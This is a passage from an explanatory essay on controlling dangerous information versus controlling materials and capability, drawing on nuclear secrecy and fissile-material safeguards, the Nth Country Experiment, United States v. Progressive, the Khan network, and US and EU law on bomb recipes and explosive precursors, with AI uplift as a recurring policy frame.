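# Controlling dangerous information and controlling the means to act on it

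## What it means to control information or capability

Someone who sets out to cause serious harm usually needs to know how to do it, and also needs materials, equipment, skill and money. Governments, companies and scientific bodies can restrict the knowledge by classifying a document, withholding a paper or training an AI model to refuse a question. They can restrict access to the rest by licensing a chemical, guarding a stockpile or checking who a customer is before shipping an order. The choice between these approaches has come up over nuclear weapons, explosives, drugs, encryption software, 3D-printed guns and pathogens, and now over AI models, which can supply instructions, carry out tasks and, in some cases, circulate as files that anyone can download.

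Nuclear weapons show the difference between controlling information and controlling capability. In 1964 the Livermore Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed weapons for the US government, asked three young physicists with no background in weapons design to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They worked on it part-time and submitted a design in 1967. According to *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (Nautilus, 2026), a weapons designer later told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Unlike outsiders, they had help from anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the results of any tests they proposed. Even so, the main thing they still needed to build the weapon was plutonium or enriched uranium.

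### The terms, and the steps to harm

Dangerous information is knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm, such as a design, a recipe, a genetic sequence or a method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines a wider category, which covers the risk from true information that spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his scheme on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates data hazards, such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where the general idea creates risk even without the details. It also includes attention hazards, where drawing attention to information that is already public increases the risk. Secrecy offers less protection once the dangerous idea is public. One of the Livermore physicists said that their big advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb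 could work, which no government could classify after Hiroshima.

Capability to act is everything the harm requires besides information, which can include people and organisations as well as things. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an admittedly incomplete list for a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, somewhere to test the device, and institutions able to run a large construction project.

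There are usually five steps between the intention and the harm. Some of them are control points, where somebody can check, refuse or record what is happening.

| Step | What the person needs | Who may be able to check, refuse or record |
|---|---|---|
| Finding instructions | A text, design or file | Publishers, archives, websites, AI companies |
| Understanding them | Background training, or someone to explain | Teachers, AI companies |
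| Obtaining materials and machines | Supplies, equipment, services, money | Sellers, carriers, customs and licensing offices |
| Carrying out the work | Practised skill, time, a place to work | Employers, laboratories, the police if someone notices |
| Using the result | Access to a target | Police, guards, whoever protects the target |

Different fields divide the path differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) splits a biological attack into six stages. The main barrier is information at the first stage and physical constraints, institutions or practised skill at the other five. The count is partly arbitrary, since an analyst could merge two physical stages or divide the informational one. The exercise is more useful for identifying what would stop a person at each stage.

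### Tacit knowledge

Someone can read instructions and still be unable to follow them. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) describes tacit knowledge as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". Their newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can ride one but few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride by handing over a list of instructions.

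The Soviet anthrax programme shows how much this can matter even among professionals. An institute in Russia designed the weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant took five years to produce it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the Russian institute came to work beside them, and that fitting the process to the new site then took three more years. She argues that some of the missing skill belonged to the team as a whole rather than to any individual. A team builds up this kind of skill by working together and tends to lose it when its members separate.

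Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats a lack of tacit knowledge as one of the main obstacles to biological weapons and thinks that analysts badly overrate written protocols. Dennis thinks it probably won't stop a nuclear programme, but will cause more early failures, raise the cost and lengthen the work, giving other governments time to notice and respond. He also points out that the barrier can shrink. The polymerase chain reaction, a standard method of copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who had the knack, but manufacturers have since built much of that skill into a machine. When laboratories can buy a skill that once took years to acquire, the seller becomes a possible control point.

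Most of this evidence comes from states trying to reproduce complicated weapons to a high standard. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly. The need for tacit knowledge is probably a weaker barrier wherever a crude result is enough.

### Why copies and materials behave differently

In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and transfer by impersonal means. Copying a file leaves the original in place. The publisher can take the page down, but can't know how many readers kept a copy, and those readers can make more copies at almost no cost. Restriction therefore works best before the first release and gets steadily weaker afterwards.

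Materials differ from information in ways that make them easier to control. A kilogram of material is in one place at a time, and an inspector can weigh it and check the result against the records. Someone has to deliver it, usually to an address. A buyer who uses it up has to come back for more, so a seller who missed the first purchase may catch the second. Machines fall between information and materials, because a single purchase can serve for years. Services are easier to withdraw than materials or machines, because the provider has to perform them each time and can decline the next request.

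Skill is more like a material than a file, because a government can keep track of the people who have it and nobody can copy it quickly. Dennis reports that even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 fully proficient weapons designers, and that the laboratories needed roughly ten years to train one.

This contrast has two limits. Some materials are too common to count. Carrigan also warns that cutting off the supply of nuclear material completely would still leave people who know how to make more, so she wants governments to watch training as closely as shipments.

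### Multiplying the steps

Risk analysts put these pieces together by multiplying. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate a risk as the frequency with which someone sets a chain of events in motion, times the probability that the whole chain completes, times the harm if it does. The middle term is the one that controls on information and capability mostly aim at. Reducing the five steps to three factors gives:

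P(harm) = P(has instructions) × P(obtains the means, given instructions) × P(executes successfully, given both)

Each probability applies only to people who got through the factors before it. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 people who intend some harm in a given year.

| Invented case | Has instructions | Obtains the means | Executes successfully | Chance of harm | Harms per 1,000 people |
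|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Websites remove the instructions | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 9 |
| Sellers must license buyers | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 2.5 |
| Both controls | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00225 | 2.25 |
| An aid doubles the first factor | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 20 |
| An aid doubles all three factors | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 80 |

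Halving any factor halves the product, so the arithmetic gives no general reason to prefer controls on information or controls on capability. The choice depends on how much each factor can be reduced and what that costs. In the invented case, removal does little because copies survive elsewhere, while licensing cuts the second factor by three quarters. Suppose removal costs $1 million a year and licensing $20 million, including the burden on honest readers and buyers. Removal alone prevents one harm for $1 million, and licensing alone prevents 7.5 at about $2.7 million each. Once licensing is in place, removal prevents only another quarter of a harm, at a cost of $4 million per harm. A government that values preventing each harm at $10 million should therefore do both, while one that values it at $3 million should only license buyers.

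In real cases, a control that changes one factor may change the others too. If removing the instructions mainly deters people who give up easily, and those people would have failed in the workshop anyway, the first factor can halve while the number of harms hardly falls. Anterola and colleagues partly address this by estimating the probabilities separately for actors of different ability.

The other complication is substitution. Anterola and colleagues compute the chance that a person gets past a stage with several independent routes as one minus the chance that every route fails. With three routes that each work half the time, the chance is 87.5%, and closing one lowers it only to 75%. The same formula applies to copies of a text. If ten sites carry the instructions and a searcher has an even chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 99.9%. Taking down five sites lowers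 it only to about 97%.

### When one aid raises several factors

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed with a given aid than with what was already available. In the invented case, an aid that makes the instructions perfectly available doubles the risk. It can't do more because a probability cannot exceed one. The smaller factors could rise further, the second fivefold and the third tenfold. Anterola and colleagues make the related point that in biology, even very large help at the informational stages may not substantially raise the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain very hard. This is right about the absolute change, but doubling one factor still doubles the overall chance, and doubling a small chance of catastrophe may be reason enough to act.

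An aid that increases several factors at once can raise the risk more, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues call the comfort people take from the physical barriers a time-limited assumption, since laboratory automation and design software may turn some physical obstacles into informational ones. They add that none of the systems they review has demonstrated the whole path to a weapon.

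Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds a model of this kind using estimates instead of invented numbers. He considers an epidemic caused by one to five people, and supposes that future AI helps with both laboratory skill and planning. He estimates that, without further safeguards, this help would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. In the model, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the people who gain the ability are in groups whose members he expects to attempt attacks much less often than trained laboratory biologists. The ranges are very wide (0.02% to 1.4% before, 0.15% to 13% after). The outside experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. Such figures are best used to locate disagreements,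 since records of past attacks are too sparse to settle them.

Measuring uplift directly means comparing people who have the aid with people who don't, ideally after assigning them at random. Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK government's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for improvement between versions of a model. Researchers also disagree about what a trial should deliver. Gipiškis and colleagues want a stricter statistical threshold than usual before anyone claims a new effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for these studies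 and favours close description of how people's behaviour changes, for a specified actor with specified motives and resources. Under both approaches, a measured uplift is specific to the people, task and baseline studied.

### Four questions for each case

Asking the same questions about each case helps us compare cases as different as a bomb design and an encryption program. We first ask who holds the instructions. Secrecy can keep the first factor low if the holders are a few dozen people under contract to one government, but it mostly can't if anyone with an internet connection has them. We then ask who holds the means, and whether those holders can tell a dangerous customer from an ordinary one. Finally, we ask whether the authorities restricted the instructions or the means, and what happened afterward.

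The last question is the hardest to answer. Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, so we can't judge a new rule by whether attacks fell afterwards. A decade without attacks might mean that the rule worked, or that hardly anyone was trying. Refused sales, delayed programmes and buyers who switched to another supplier are often better evidence of a control's effect than the number of attacks.

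## Nuclear weapon designs and fissile material

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States restricts both nuclear weapon designs and the plutonium and enriched uranium used in them.

The Act puts design information into a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists. It stays secret until officials remove it from the category. The government interprets this rule as applying even to a design that somebody works out at home without seeing a secret document.

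Restricted Data also covers nuclear energy, so some private companies need access to part of it. The Code of Federal Regulations (1976) lets permit holders see certain kinds of Restricted Data, but nothing about the design, manufacture or use of weapons. The statute published by GovInfo also lets officials return some weapon design information to the category after removing it. This restores the legal duty of secrecy but doesn't recover copies that people made in the meantime.

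The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses private holders of fissile material, while the Department of Energy manages the government's weapons stock. Holders must guard the material, measure it and keep records of every movement. The rules get stricter as the quantity rises, and the strictest apply to holdings of at least 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

| | Restricted Data | Special nuclear material |
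|---|---|---|
| When control begins | When someone produces the information | When someone produces, imports or receives the material |
| What a holder needs | A security clearance and a reason to know | A licence or government authority, guards and measured records |
| What a breach leaves behind | Copies that nobody can count | A shortage that an inventory may reveal |

### What international safeguards measure

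The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree to declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. The inspectors don't guard anything. They compare records with measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. At each plant they check the following sum:

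Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The agency defines a "significant quantity" to judge how large a discrepancy would matter. This is the approximate amount of material with which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For uranium below 20%, which would need further enrichment, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for manufacturing losses and are a planning standard for inspections, not the minimum a bomb requires. The agency also aims to detect a diversion within a set time, ranging from one month for separated plutonium to one year for low-enriched uranium.

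Measurement error limits what the accounts can show. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The accounts could therefore appear to balance even if enough plutonium for several bombs were missing, so inspectors also need the seals and cameras. Iraq exposed a different weakness before 1991 by running a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

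### The Nth Country Experiment

The Livermore exercise described earlier was officially called the Nth Country Experiment. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, analysts had started using "Nth country" for any future nuclear state after France became the fourth in 1960.

Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates, who began half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an Army officer who also had a new doctorate in physics, joined them full-time in March 1965. Pipkorn left the following year. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total effort at three person-years over two and a half years.

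The anonymous bomb designers who helped the physicists were a committee of senior laboratory staff, acting as the imaginary country's support teams. Everyone had to communicate about the design in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret through a facial expression. Even so, the physicists created Restricted Data as they worked, so they needed security clearances to hold their own notebooks.

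Dobson and Selden chose the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because they found it more interesting. They thought they could have finished the easier one much sooner. They completed a draft report in December 1966, and the laboratory assessed the design in a hypothetical test in April 1967. They then toured government agencies, presenting their results in the style of a television news programme.

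The experiment couldn't show that the three people who designed the weapon, or the country they stood for, could have built it. One of the operating rules that Frank reproduces required them to assume that any material could be made in any shape, which removed procurement and manufacture from the problem. Two Livermore physicists, Eby and Germain, reviewed the design and wrote, in the part of their critique that survives redaction, that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The Nuclear Museum notes that heavy redaction makes the extent of their disagreement unclear.

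It is also hard to know how far the result generalises. Frank told a briefing audience that he doubted just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, where they recorded several possible leaks, including chance remarks by colleagues. But they couldn't discuss their ideas with experienced staff, and a real government could have used a larger team.

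Still, the experiment's design took only three person-years. An appendix summarised by the National Security Archive identifies plutonium production as the major expense. A typical estimate was $60 million for the production facilities and about $10 million a year to run them, with several hundred staff. This difference is a large part of the case for concentrating on material, although some writers doubt that the lesson applies to AI, because AI's costs keep falling.

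When the Department of Energy released the report, it removed the physicists' list of sources. The sources were all public, but the list would have saved a reader the work of finding and selecting them. The same issue had reached a court in 1979.

### United States v. Progressive

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, believed that secrecy about nuclear weapons prevented proper public debate. He used open sources and his own inferences to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. The trial judge's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) describe what happened next.

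The magazine's managing editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy, and the department received a copy on 27 February 1979. Officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data, asked the magazine not to publish that portion, and offered to help rewrite it. On 7 March the magazine replied that it would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Warren issued a temporary order against publication.

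The magazine argued that the information was already public and that the government was relying on conjecture. The government replied that some of the information had never appeared in print, and that even public facts could become dangerous when someone combined them correctly. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, swore that the public literature did not contain the main design concepts in the article.

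Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because building one took large-scale industry and a group of talented scientists. But he was concerned that the article could help a "medium size nation" move faster by avoiding dead ends. As an example, he said that French physicists in the 1930s had left an important step out of their chain-reaction equations and nobody had noticed for about a year. He also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first successful American test.

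He then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but that people could correct this later, unlike a nuclear war to which wrongly allowing publication might contribute. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibits disclosing Restricted Data when there is reason to believe the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. No comparable statute had applied in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

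On 26 March Warren offered both sides mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists. They did not agree to it, and he issued a preliminary injunction. To his knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

He compared how bad the two mistakes would be but did not estimate how much publication would change the chance of the worse one, and this weakens his reasoning. The added risk from publication is the harm multiplied by how much publication raises its probability. A huge harm can justify acting on a small increase, but the increase may be close to zero if the same information is about to appear elsewhere.

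In *Knowing Machines*, a 1996 collection that includes a chapter written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie says that the lawsuit backfired. It drew attention to Morland's article and in effect officially confirmed some of his inferences. It also made collecting hydrogen bomb information a cause for civil libertarians. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the original weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified the report by mistake. Warren still refused to lift the injunction in June.

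Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then gave his own account of the hydrogen bomb in a letter to a US senator. The *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed the letter on 16 September. The government moved to drop its case the next day, because restraining one magazine could no longer keep the information secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, about six months later than planned.

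Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that Warren's opinion still provides a precedent for judges in classification cases. The precedent is fairly weak, since no higher court ever decided whether the government may suppress Restricted Data that a private citizen has worked out independently. The injunction delayed publication by about six months but made interest in the secret much wider. No country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, but that is little evidence of whether the delay mattered.

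### Whether the knowledge can be lost

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, even though designs leak readily, because tacit knowledge disappears if nobody practises it. After a gap of perhaps two generations, a country might have to reinvent the bomb even if all the documents survived.

Some of their evidence comes from the wartime project. By early 1943 physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb and much of the relevant nuclear physics. MacKenzie recounts that the first plan for Los Alamos provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, because tasks that had looked routine needed new engineering, new instruments and much trial and error.

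MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out important physics and had to be corrected with test explosions. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25% of it. Designers learned from experience when to trust the program, and MacKenzie and Spinardi expected much of that judgement to fade if testing stopped for long enough.

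Their remaining evidence comes from the history of copying weapons. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out that Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original had taken. But the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, so the comparison isn't a clean test of tacit knowledge. The Livermore laboratory, which the United States opened in 1952, didn't face that obstacle. Dennis reports that its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. They were also trying unfamiliar designs and materials, which could partly explain the failures.

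The most obvious objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that one country after another has built nuclear weapons anyway. Dennis accepts that tacit knowledge rarely moved between programmes but thinks each new programme recreated it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a later country learns from its predecessors how hard the task is and can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. The Nth Country Experiment also counts against them to some extent, because it suggests that capable newcomers can do much of the design work from published sources. It did not test manufacturing skills, because its rules assumed they were available.

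Later writers have used the argument mainly in debates about disarmament. Some strategists hope that countries could give up their weapons and still deter each other by keeping the ability to rebuild them. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle* (Foreign Policy In Focus) quotes an analyst named Ford, who warns that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside its materials and institutions. This version of the claim seems more defensible, because a country that had lost its designers but kept a stock of plutonium would be much closer to a bomb than one that had lost both.

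### The Khan network and the knowledge of how to make material

Controlling fissile material depends on the material being hard to make, and leaked information can make production easier. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers, and later led an enrichment programme there. This leak made it easier to produce fissile material, the scarce input to a weapon, so it probably mattered far more than the leak of a weapon design would have.

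Pakistan may offer a comparison of weapon designs and fissile material. According to news reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up the Pakistani bomb, because Pakistan's scientists still had to learn how to build one. The centrifuge programme gave the country its own continuing supply of highly enriched uranium.

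Khan later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran bought drawings and components, and after many years of work had a large enrichment programme. Libya ordered a nearly complete system. In October 2003 American and European officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched, and in December Libya gave up its weapons programme. It also handed over weapon design documents it had obtained from the network. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the equipment, and says the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill it lacked.

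Besides giving its customers information, the network had to make, ship and service machines. Each of those activities gave governments a chance to notice and intervene, whereas drawings could have crossed a border unseen. Export controls on specialised machines and metals rely on this difference. They make it harder for a country to build several thousand centrifuges, even if it can learn how they work.

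### How much secrecy and material control each contribute

A simple model helps to show when the secrecy of designs matters. Suppose a government can work on its material and its design at the same time, and must finish both before it builds a weapon:

Years to first weapon = the longer of (years to get material, years to design) + years to build

The numbers below are invented.

| Invented case | Material | Design | Building | Years to first weapon |
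|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 8 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Weapon design leaks | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Enrichment method leaks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Government buys stolen material | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Stolen material and leaked design | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first two cases the design leak makes no difference, because the scientists have to wait for material anyway. With stolen material, the same leak halves the time. MacKenzie makes this point about the former Soviet Union, where alarming but inconclusive evidence in the 1990s suggested that controls on fissile material had broken down. If a group can buy fissile material, a great deal depends on what else it has to know. The model leaves out money and the risk of discovery, which both tend to make the material stage even harder.

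The historical record mostly fits the first two rows. By 1945 the US government had published a reasonably detailed history of the wartime project, and by the late 1980s an illustrated book for general readers discussed weapon design in detail. Still, the number of nuclear states grew slowly. Iraq had scientists, money and a government determined to get the bomb, but Mackenzie and Spinardi note that it had not produced enough material for a single weapon when it was defeated in 1991. South Africa took shortcuts in building its weapons but had to enrich its own uranium.

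Controls on weapon designs and fissile material only partly explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Many of the countries he had in mind could have produced the material but chose not to, because they had American protection, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or saw little use for a bomb. For countries that did try, getting the material has usually been a bigger obstacle than designing the weapon, and secrecy has probably helped most by protecting the methods of producing the material. Secrecy about weapon designs is more of a backup, and would matter most if someone obtained the material without having to make it.

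## Recipes for explosives and drugs, and the sale of their ingredients

Recipes for explosives and illegal drugs have been in print for decades, and some recent attackers have asked chatbots for help. Many of the ingredients are also used in ordinary products such as fertiliser, cleaning fluid and cold medicine. Sharing the recipes is punishable only in narrow circumstances, and governments put most of their effort into controlling who can buy the ingredients.

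### How available the recipes were

In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Congress later ordered a study of bomb-making instructions. The US Department of Justice (1997) found at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress that were largely about making explosives and other weapons. Some came from underground publishers, and others were manuals for soldiers, road builders or farmers clearing rocks. One website offered more than 110 texts. The department printed titles and excerpts in its report because it thought the texts were already so easy to find that printing them would add no risk.

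It was harder to tell how much the recipes contributed to crime. In at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996, investigators recovered bomb-making literature that suspects had obtained from the internet. A suspect in Kansas admitted building a bomb from a *Reader's Digest* description of one used in a murder. However, most of the evidence was circumstantial. A manual in a suspect's house suggests that he used it but doesn't show that he would have failed without it.

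National figures didn't settle the question either. Bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the FBI did not examine whether published instructions had contributed. FBI counts reprinted by the National Academies Press show that bombings then fell from 1,916 in 1994 to 1,562 in 1995, as more people were getting access to the internet.

Many of the recipes were also dangerous to follow, and one too flawed for a competent attack could still hurt curious teenagers. In 1996 a member of an online discussion group complained that he had tried one and nearly blown his arms off. The same year, two boys aged 11 and 14 were badly burned in a Massachusetts kitchen while following instructions from the internet.

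### The law against teaching bomb-making

In June 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on sharing bomb-making information for criminal purposes. The Senate approved it unanimously, but negotiators from the two houses of Congress replaced it with the study. The US Department of Justice agreed that existing law had gaps. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, and aiding and abetting generally requires that somebody commit the crime. A person who gave a recipe to a would-be bomber, hoping he would use it, might therefore escape punishment if the police stopped the bomber before he acted.

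The department also thought the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, almost certainly ruled out a general ban on manuals. American courts rarely let the government punish people for publishing true information they obtained lawfully, especially if it is already public. Even with a ban, the information would have remained available in encyclopedias and industrial manuals, which Congress was not going to ban.

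But the same information can be harmless in one setting and part of a crime in another. The department gave the example of a professor who shows architecture students the blueprints of a bank. Someone who gives a robber the same blueprints to help with a robbery is an accomplice, even if the blueprints came from a textbook.

Congress passed a version of the department's proposal in August 1999. Passage took three Congresses, partly because of concerns about free speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*. The law, subsection 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code, creates two offences. The first is teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives, other destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. The second is giving someone such information while knowing that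 they intend to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, according to the text reproduced by TRAC, which collects records of federal law enforcement.

Courts usually say that a person "knows" about a future event only if it is practically certain, and prosecutors can rarely prove that about somebody else's crime. The department therefore drafted the second offence to depend on what the recipient intends at the time. The department thought it would be enough to prove that the speaker was aware of a high probability that the recipient had criminal plans.

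A separate law on transferring explosive materials, passed in 1996, is easier to break:

| Conduct | What prosecutors must prove about the person's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Publishing instructions for anyone to read | Intent that someone use them for a federal crime of violence |
| Giving instructions to a particular person | Knowledge that this person intends such a crime |
| Transferring explosive materials | Knowledge, or reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use them for a violent or drug trafficking crime |

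The department considered using "reasonable cause to believe" for information too, but warned that it might deter publishers who suspected that a few of their readers were dangerous. A shop can turn away one customer and keep serving the rest, but a publisher usually can't choose its readers. Withdrawing a manual from everyone may be the only way to keep it from the dangerous ones.

### Rice v. Paladin

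In 1992 James Perry ordered *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from Paladin Press. The next year he used many of its instructions to murder three people in Maryland. Lawrence Horn had hired him to kill Horn's ex-wife and their disabled son so that Horn would receive $2 million held in trust for the boy. Perry also killed the boy's nurse. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

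Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected it regardless of its intentions, so it conceded, for the sake of argument, that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had assisted Perry. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997).

The main dispute was over *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects people who advocate breaking the law, unless they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The appeals court held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed instructions supplied to help criminals. It relied partly on *United States v. Barnett*, a 1982 case about a man who sold instructions by post for making illegal drugs. The court in that case had held that using the printed word did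 not automatically protect him from a search or prosecution.

News organisations warned that the decision would expose them to lawsuits whenever somebody copied a crime from a report or a film. The Fourth Circuit replied that journalists and film-makers almost never intend to help criminals. It also doubted that many claims would succeed against publishers of manuals on activities that are sometimes lawful. The publisher would need to have intended the crime, and foreseeable misuse would not be enough.

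Paladin's concession that it meant to help murderers makes the ruling much less useful against ordinary bomb or drug recipes than it first appears. Few publishers will concede this, and many manuals on explosives have lawful readers. The court did say that a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent from the book and its marketing, so the concession may not have been essential.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. Paladin settled with the families in 1999 and stopped selling the book, after selling about 13,000 copies. A few years later, a web search still turned up about eight copies, according to notes in the Berkman Center's *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech*. The lawsuit gave publishers a reason not to sell similar books but did little to make this one unavailable.

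### Why intent, specificity and lawful uses matter

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2004), the American law professor Eugene Volokh points out that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided when the government may punish people for giving out information that helps criminals. He considers bomb recipes together with more ordinary cases, such as articles on security flaws and newspaper reports that name a witness to a crime.

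Volokh starts from the premise that most of this speech has lawful uses as well as harmful ones. An explanation of how criminals pick locks may help a burglar, but it may also persuade a homeowner to buy a better lock. Voters may need technical details to judge whether a law is working, and novelists use them to make a story convincing. Banning the information would deny it to all these people. Volokh thinks the case for a ban is much stronger when the information has virtually no lawful use, as with somebody else's computer password.

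He is sceptical of tests that depend on a publisher's intent. If one publisher posts a recipe hoping that readers will use it and another posts it out of curiosity, a bomber can do the same damage with either. Intent is also difficult to prove, and jurors may guess at it from a publisher's unpopular politics. But people who deliberately help criminals are more blameworthy, and a law limited to them leaves honest publishers freer to write.

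Volokh is much more willing to punish someone who gives information to a specific person than someone who publishes it. A teacher can refuse to explain explosives to a student who has announced a plan to kill somebody and still teach everyone else. Volokh would also allow restrictions on information that could lead to extraordinarily severe harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. An article on the hydrogen bomb might fall into this group, but a published recipe for an ordinary explosive probably wouldn't.

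Volokh therefore thinks that the second offence in 842(p) is constitutional and the first is not. He gives this view in *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, and accepts that there are plausible arguments on the other side. The courts could have considered the first offence in the case of Austin, a website operator, but he pleaded guilty in 2002. Volokh mentions that a 1999 Senate bill would have extended the same approach to drug recipes.

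### European controls on explosives precursors

The European Union took a different approach by regulating the ingredients. Regulation 2019/1148 covers chemicals that people can use to make explosives at home and divides them into restricted and reportable precursors. It has applied since February 2021, when it replaced a weaker regulation from 2013.

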